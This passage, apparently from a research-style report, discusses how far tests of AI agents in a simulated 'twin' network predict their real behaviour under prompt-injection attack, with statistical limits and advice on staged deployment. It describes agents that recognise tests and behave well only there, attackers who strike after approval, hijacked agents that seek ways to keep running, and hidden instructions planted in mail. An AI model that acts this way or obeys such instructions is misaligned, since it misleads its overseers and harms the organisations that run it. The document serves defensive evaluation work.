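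They fixed these estimates and tried them on a new arrangement in which a door sensor switched a lamp. The passes here came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices. The researchers scored each method with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), so lower is better:

| Method | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
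|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass and assume a 1% risk | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Use past failure rates for the route and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Look up past timings for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's grouped estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting a pass in simulation was the worst method both times. The grouped estimates beat the simpler failure rates in all 11 sessions, but the device-by-device lookup did far better than the grouped estimates in the eight later sessions, which had controlled lighting. Six of those eight sessions produced identical results, so the eight are weaker evidence than eight independent tests.

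The failure rates may not apply elsewhere. In 200 trials at an office and a second home, the researchers found no false clearances for the properties they could judge. The relays there reported a new state only after the device had confirmed it. The researchers couldn't test very short delays at either site because the cameras weren't precise enough.

Most of these trials followed fixed plans, but in some a live agent chose the actions. One agent, which planned its steps in advance, acted as expected in all 32 trials and showed a similar pattern of failures. Another, which chose one step at a time, matched the plan in only 23 of 32. It did something else in six trials and nothing in three, so those nine had no matching pair of runs to compare. A hijacked agent in a twin could easily cause the same problem.

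### Other comparisons of tool-using agents

Simulated people can distort results as much as simulated equipment can. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how one customer-service agent performed on the same 165 tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

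The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely lost patience. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49% of messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people. Instructions revised to correct this made some habits more human but lowered the overall similarity score. The people were also playing roles, so real customers might behave differently from both groups.

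Scripted staff who always answer promptly would make the example firm's response to an attack look better than it is. The study recommends using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The firm could have the employees who receive its alarms repeat those tasks.

Several studies with similar aims don't compare simulated runs with real ones. One is *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), first titled *When Simulation Lies*. It added faults to 199 short tasks, basing the faults on problems reported by software developers and in earlier research. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading information about tools lowered it by about 40 points, and errors such as timeouts by about 30. These figures suggest which faults to include in a twin, but they don't show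 how often agents fail in real use.

*AndroidReality* (2026) also adds disturbances to phone tasks, but runs them only in an emulator. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does compare simulated tools with real ones, using 50 recorded interactions to check the replies of 14 simulated tools. It doesn't test whether an agent would behave the same way with both.

### What carries over to a compromised agent

OpenAI's forecasts are based on a sample of ordinary user messages, but an attacker chooses messages because they work and changes them when they stop working. If a mail agent obeys hidden instructions in one of every 10,000 normal messages, that rate barely helps predict how it will respond to a message written to deceive it.

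Williams and colleagues also caution that their results aren't evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do. An agent that obtains an administrator key undergoes such a change. Their main method generates only one reply at a time, whereas a hijacked agent may act for hours and respond to what it finds.

Their method of separating errors does apply here. If the twin's estimate of healthy agents' mistakes is off by a factor of three, the firm has no reason to expect a better forecast for hijacked agents. An accurate estimate for healthy agents is encouraging, but it doesn't test the parts of the network that only an attacker would use.

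The lamp results apply best to questions about equipment and permissions, such as how long a revoked key keeps working. They are much less useful for predicting an agent's choices, because an agent, unlike a lamp, may look for another way to keep running.

No known study compares a twin's forecast with a real compromise. Such a study would need a firm that had recorded its forecast before an attack, kept good evidence during the attack and was willing to publish both.

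The nearest case is a replay of real incidents that had already happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when employees used a long-running model and that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. But OpenAI notes that a replay may not produce the same action again, because the model's choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. The exercise tested the safeguards and produced no forecast that could be checked against real events.

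The example firm could make a limited comparison of its own. Suppose its engineers send the twin 50 letters, each with a hidden instruction that asks only for a ticket with an invented reference number, and the twin's mail agents ignore every instruction. The engineers could then send the same letters to production and remove any such tickets before another agent reads them. If the production agents obey four letters, the false clearance risk for that set is 8%. The engineers should also send the letters through the twin again. If the twin's agents obey four this time, the gap may come from agents behaving inconsistently between runs, not from a difference between the twin and production.

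This would test only the first hand-off. To check a forecast of what a hijacked deployment agent would do with its administrator keys, the firm would have to run one on its real servers.

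## What a twin result can and cannot support

After a month of tests in the twin, the example firm's managers will want to know what they can conclude. They might make any of four claims, and each needs something different from the twin:

| Claim | Example at the firm | What the twin has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful path exists | A stranger's letter can lead to a command on the payroll server | The accounts, keys and hand-offs on that one path |
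| One defence does better than another | Approving work orders by hand stops more attacks than filtering incoming mail | Nothing exactly, as long as its errors affect both defences about equally |
| Harm occurs at a given rate | Mail agents obey 2% of hostile letters | The mix of tasks and attacks, the workload and the agents' behaviour |
| Harm will not occur | No hijacked mail agent will ever reach payroll | Everything that could happen in production, including attacks nobody has thought of |

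### Finding a path and finding none

A single successful attack in the twin is enough to suggest a path that engineers can then check in production. If the attack ended with a deployment agent's key opening the payroll server, they can look up that key in production's permission list. They can also send a harmless, marked ticket along the same hand-offs to see whether the agents pass it on. Even a crude twin is useful here, because engineers can catch its mistakes when they check production. If the attack relied on an old program that production has since replaced, they lose only an hour ruling out the path.

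If testers run 300 attacks on the twin and find no path, the engineers have nothing specific to inspect. The testers may have missed a path because the twin lacks an account that production has, or because they didn't think of the right attack. To confirm the result, the engineers would have to rule out every path in production.

Testers can show that no path exists only when they can list all the cases. With 30 mail agents and 40 servers, there are 1,200 pairs, and a script could try every one in production, without a twin. If every login failed, the test would show that no mail agent could log in directly to any server that day. It wouldn't reveal a route through a shared folder that nobody had listed.

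Tests of models have the same asymmetry. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that one reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, while a test that finds no harmful output is hardly any evidence that other methods would also fail to elicit one.

### Comparing two defences

A twin can correctly show which of two defences is better even when its estimates of attack success rates are wrong. For example, if attacks succeed against the two defences 10% and 4% of the time in the twin, and 20% and 8% of the time in production, the twin's rates are half the production rates, but the second defence is better in both.

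A comparison of defences in a twin fails when an error in the twin affects only one of them. For example, one defence might be a paragraph in the system prompt that tells agents to be wary of unusual mail. If the twin's invented mail looks odd, that paragraph will work better in the twin than in production.

Comparisons also require more tests when harms are rare. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. By the same formula, they need only about 62 runs each to distinguish 20% from 40%. The firm should therefore compare its defences using attacks that often succeed, even if most real attacks are weaker.

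### The argument against using a twin to predict behaviour

The claims about rates and about the absence of harm both concern what agents will do in production later. A sceptic could argue that a twin provides no evidence about this:

1. The agent may tell the copy from the original, and behave well only in the copy.
2. The attacker adapts to the tests.
3. The network and the model change after the tests.
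4. Rare events don't appear in a limited sample.
5. Therefore, what an agent does in the twin is not evidence of what it will do in production.

The first premise is well supported, but detection is often imperfect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 models that anyone can download. Twenty-four recognised tests better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Newer commercial models can do considerably better, as the Petri comparisons showed. The paper also found that a model's ability to detect a test and the effect on its behaviour vary independently, so a high detection score doesn't show how much a result is distorted. An agent that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also cautions.

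*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the strongest support for scepticism about twin results. It proves that if two models respond identically to everything that can happen in a test, no analysis of the results can tell them apart, however many times the test is run. The proof doesn't cover a compromised agent that recognises the twin only nine times out of ten, because the agent may misbehave the tenth time and be caught.

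An attacker can meet the condition more easily by waiting. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who leaves a system alone until it has passed its test, and interferes afterwards. If nobody inspects the system after that, the attacker can cause at least this many extra harmful events on average:

$$H \times (v - p) \times (1 - \gamma)$$

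Here $H$ is the number of tasks after approval, $v$ is the rate of harm under attack, $p$ is the normal rate, and $1-\gamma$ is the minimum probability that a healthy system passes the test. One of the firm's mail agents does 1,500 tasks in 30 days. If an attack makes 10% of them harmful, the normal rate is zero, and healthy agents pass 95% of the time, the firm can expect about 143 harmful tasks. The formula doesn't include the strictness of the test. A harder test helps only if it also fails more healthy agents, or if someone keeps monitoring the agents after approval.

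Singh tried this attack on an agent doing simulated banking tasks and measured about two extra security violations in every four tasks after approval. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, so the effect may differ in size on current models. The premise also matters less for cruder attackers. Someone who sends the same white-text invoice to thousands of firms isn't adapting to this firm's tests, so the twin can show how the firm's mail agents respond to it.

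Changes made after a test limit how long its result remains useful. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes altered models that passed the same tests of safety, honesty and privacy as the originals. After a single small training step on harmless data, the altered models behaved much worse, while the originals stayed stable. This fragility was built in deliberately, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not how common it is. A provider's update is still a good reason to repeat the tests, though the earlier results remain evidence about the previous version.

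The fourth premise is weaker than it sounds, because a sample can contain information about events that never occurred in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. This trend made it possible to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as had been tested. Such forecasts assume that later queries resemble the earlier ones, which may not be true of an attacker's letter.

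### No evidence or weak evidence?

A test result is evidence about whether an agent is compromised if the result is more likely in one case than in the other. A clean run is therefore no evidence only if compromised and healthy agents are equally likely to pass. The four premises establish that they are equally likely only when the attacker can perfectly imitate a healthy system until the test is over.

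A clean run in a twin is evidence of future behaviour, but its weight is unknown and often small. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that the inference from test to deployment "becomes weaker" when a model behaves differently in each. The replays by Williams and colleagues also give this view some direct support, since they predicted the direction of most large changes in ordinary chat behaviour.

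*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that when an agent can tell a test from real use, no finite amount of good behaviour can establish whether it is safe or only complies while being watched. Clean runs can still make a poorly hidden flaw much less likely, even if they don't change the likelihood of a well-hidden one.

A failure in the twin is usually stronger evidence than a pass, because an agent that hides its compromise has no reason to misbehave in front of the testers. Failures are therefore worth investigating even when a pass would justify little confidence. The main exception is an agent that misbehaves because it believes nothing in the twin is real.

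### What 300 clean runs show

If each run has a probability $p$ of failing and the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ runs are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 1%. The example firm runs 3,000 tasks a day, so this result is compatible with about 30 failures a day, even if the twin copies the real network perfectly.

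*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports such a result well. Its test produced no false alarms for 20 components, which the paper reports as an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below the 20% that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. The paper adds that the result doesn't cover new types of component.

The limit rises when runs aren't independent. Suppose the 300 runs come from 10 configurations of the twin, such as a busy Monday or a quiet night, with 30 runs of each. Runs of the same configuration share a queue and the agents' memories, so they tend to end alike. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the usual correction, called the design effect, is

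$$1 + (30 - 1) \times 0.3 = 9.7$$

The 300 runs then count as only about 31 independent runs (300 / 9.7). The upper limit becomes about 9%, or roughly 280 tasks a day.

Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the clusters directly. One common model, the beta-binomial, gives each configuration its own failure rate, drawn from a smooth distribution. At the same correlation, this model gives a limit of about 4.5%. But if about a quarter of all possible configurations fail in 37% of runs and the others never fail, the correlation is also 0.3 and the limit is 9.5%. The firm can't tell from a clean record which model is right, or even what the correlation is, because every run had the same result. It would have to take the correlation from earlier tests that produced failures. The more cautious figure to report is 9%.

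Testing more configurations helps much more than adding runs to the same ones. If the firm doubles the runs in each of the 10 configurations from 30 to 60, the 600 runs count as 32 independent runs instead of 31. If it tests 20 configurations 30 times each, they count as 62.

A clean record is stronger evidence against common harms than against rare ones. In Kaur's calculation, a record of 520 clean prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%. If both rates are ten times lower, the same record is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

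Testing becomes impractical for very rare harms. To rule out a rate of one in 10 million, the firm would need about 30 million clean runs, which is as many tasks as its agents do in 27 years. Kaur concludes that claims about such rare harms need support other than clean tests. The firm could, for example, remove a permission so that the harmful action is impossible.

### Repeated attacks and new kinds of failure

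Attackers can also try more than once. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests that start an agent at each step of a dangerous task and check whether it completes that step. In one example, the agent fails all 10 tests of each step in a four-step task. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts.

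A hostile letter at the example firm also has to pass four steps, one for each kind of agent. Suppose an attempt at any one step succeeds 10% of the time and the attacker can make 100 attempts in total. If every failure means starting again with a new letter, the chance of reaching the servers is less than 1%. If the hostile ticket stays in the queue and the attacker can continue from there, the chance is over 99%. Testers should therefore record what remains in the system after a failed attack.

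These calculations assume that each step is no easier in production than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this assumption.

After engineers fix the failures that tests find, they need to know how likely a new kind of failure is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Good-Turing estimator, a 1953 method that estimates this probability by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If six kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 300 runs, the chance of a new kind in the next run is about 2%.

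An ordinary upper limit on this chance is valid only if the testers decide in advance how many runs to do. Li and colleagues calculate a limit that remains valid however often the testers check it, so the testers can stop as soon as it falls below their target.

### How much a clean test should reassure

Bayes' theorem shows how a test result should change the probability that an agent is compromised. Suppose the firm starts with a 5% probability. A compromised agent recognises the twin 90% of the time and then behaves well. When it doesn't recognise the twin, it misbehaves in 80% of tests. Its chance of passing is

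$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$$

If a healthy agent always passes, the probability of compromise after one clean test is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.92}{0.05 \times 0.92 + 0.95} \approx 0.046$$

The test has lowered the probability from 5% to 4.6%. The result depends heavily on how often the agent recognises the twin:

| Chance of recognising the twin | Chance that a compromised agent passes | Probability of compromise after one clean test |
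|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 3.1% |
| 0% | 20% | 1.0% |

Repeating the test may not help much, because the same clue may reveal the twin to the agent every time. If there is a 90% chance that the agent knows such a clue, ten clean tests lower the probability that it is compromised only to 4.5%. They would lower it to 2.2% if the agent instead had an independent 90% chance of recognising the twin in each test.

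The firm doesn't know any of these percentages, but it can estimate how often its test catches a compromised agent by planting some and counting how many fail. Kaur calls this a positive control and thinks a clean result can't be weighed without one. The estimate will be too high if a real compromised agent is better than the planted ones at recognising the twin. The testers also need to know how often healthy agents fail, because if they fail as often as compromised ones, the test provides no evidence either way.

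### From the twin's rate to production's

The upper limits calculated so far apply to the twin, and Kaur shows why they don't automatically apply elsewhere. Harm might occur only in situations that are common in deployment but almost absent from the test. A test that finds no harm therefore puts no limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless something links the two settings.

One way to express the link is a number $d$, the largest difference between the twin and production in the probability of any outcome. Statisticians call it the total variation distance. The real rate can't exceed the twin's rate by more than this:

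$$p_{\text{production}} \le p_{\text{twin}} + d$$

Suppose 5% of production tasks involve something the twin never includes, such as a live exchange with a supplier, and the other tasks are identical in both settings. Then $d$ is 5%. If the limit in the twin is 1%, the limit in production is about 6%, or 180 tasks a day. The real rate would reach that limit only if every task missing from the twin went wrong. This is unlikely with ordinary mail, but an attacker might choose exactly those tasks.

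The firm can't easily show that $d$ is small. If a model correctly sorts 60% of an equal mix of transcripts from the twin and production, $d$ is at least 20 percentage points. Even an accuracy of 52.5%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, means that $d$ is at least 5 points. These are minimums because a better model might find more differences.

After a few hundred runs, improving the twin may help more than running it longer. Ten times as many independent runs would lower the twin's limit from 1% to 0.1% but leave $d$ unchanged. Testers can correct for some known differences by weighting the results. If night-time mail makes up 10% of tasks in the twin and 30% in production, they can triple its share of the total weight. Li and colleagues extend their method to differences of this kind. Weighting can't correct for tasks that never occur in the twin.

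### Writing up the result

A reader needs enough detail to judge the claim and to know when it has expired. A short write-up for the example firm might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the twin, mail agents obey at most 9% of letters containing one of five listed hidden instructions |
| Date and fidelity | Copied on 1 October; 380 replayed requests to the identity service all matched; mail volume is half of production's |
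| Isolation checks | All ten paths in the inventory tested before the first run and after the last, with no failures |
| Runs | 340 started in 10 configurations; 300 completed with no failures; 40 discarded because the model provider returned errors |
| Limits | 1% if the runs are independent, about 9% with a correlation of 0.3; neither applies directly to production |
| What voids the result | A new model version, any change to the mail agents' prompt, tools or permissions, a failed weekly replay, or 14 days |
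| Decision | Whether mail agents may open tickets without approval during a trial |

The discarded runs matter because leaving them out can make a poor result look clean. If the true failure rate is 1%, a set of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. A team that runs ten such sets has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean set, which it could then report alone. Listing the 40 provider errors lets a sceptical reader work out the worst case, which is a failure rate of 12% if all 40 runs would have been failures.

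The write-up should also state what counts as one trial. Kaur counts a hundred letters as one trial if the tester adjusts each letter after seeing the response to the last, because the attempts depend on each other. Published reports often omit such basics. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

Bad predictions should be among the conditions that void the result. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) proposes continually scoring a model of a system by how well it predicts what the system does next, and rejecting the model if its predictions keep failing. The firm could have the twin predict how many tickets the mail agents will open each day, and compare the predictions with the actual counts every week. If the predictions become poor, the engineers should withdraw the twin's other results until they know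 why. The write-up can then give each claim a verdict of clear, abstain or escalate, as in the lamp experiments.

### Using the result in a staged deployment

A clean twin result is too weak to justify giving agents full access at once, so the decision in the write-up concerns a limited trial. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced a guide to AI agents written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends testing agents in a sandbox before production, but warns that current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and that agents may change their behaviour during them.

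The six agencies therefore advise organisations to deploy agents in phases. An organisation starts with low-risk tasks and restricted access, keeps evaluating the agents, and uses the results to decide whether to increase or reduce their autonomy. People should approve high-impact actions.

The example firm currently goes against this advice by letting agents with administrator keys install changes without approval. A clean result in the twin wouldn't resolve that conflict, but a harmful path found there would be a strong reason to remove some of those keys before the trial.

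The firm might begin with one mail agent whose tickets a person approves. It could then let all 30 mail agents open tickets on their own, while people still approve the code agents' work orders. At each stage, the twin can show which permissions to remove and whether a rollback restores the servers. The guide recommends keeping a known good version of the system to return to.

Each stage also produces evidence from production itself, so differences between the twin and production don't affect it. One mail agent completes 300 real tasks in six days, and all 30 complete 3,000 in two days. If the tasks are independent and none goes wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But this limit applies mostly to ordinary mail, because few of the messages will be attacks. A patient attacker can also wait until the last stage is over.

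Monitoring therefore has to continue after the trial. In Singh's simulated banking tests, a monitor that could permanently withdraw approval reduced violations from 12 to about 4 in every 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker could see how it worked. However, the agents completed fewer tasks with the monitor in place.

The guide recommends storing logs where agents can't alter them, and restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that organisations may need live monitoring and a way to halt agents during a task. The six agencies say that, until evaluation methods mature, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

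The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* also recommends monitoring changes in an agent's surroundings, including its constraints and authorisations. Such changes can void a twin result, so the firm can use the same alert for both purposes. When someone gives the mail agents a new permission, for example, a person goes back to approving the agents' tickets until the engineers have updated the twin and repeated the tests.
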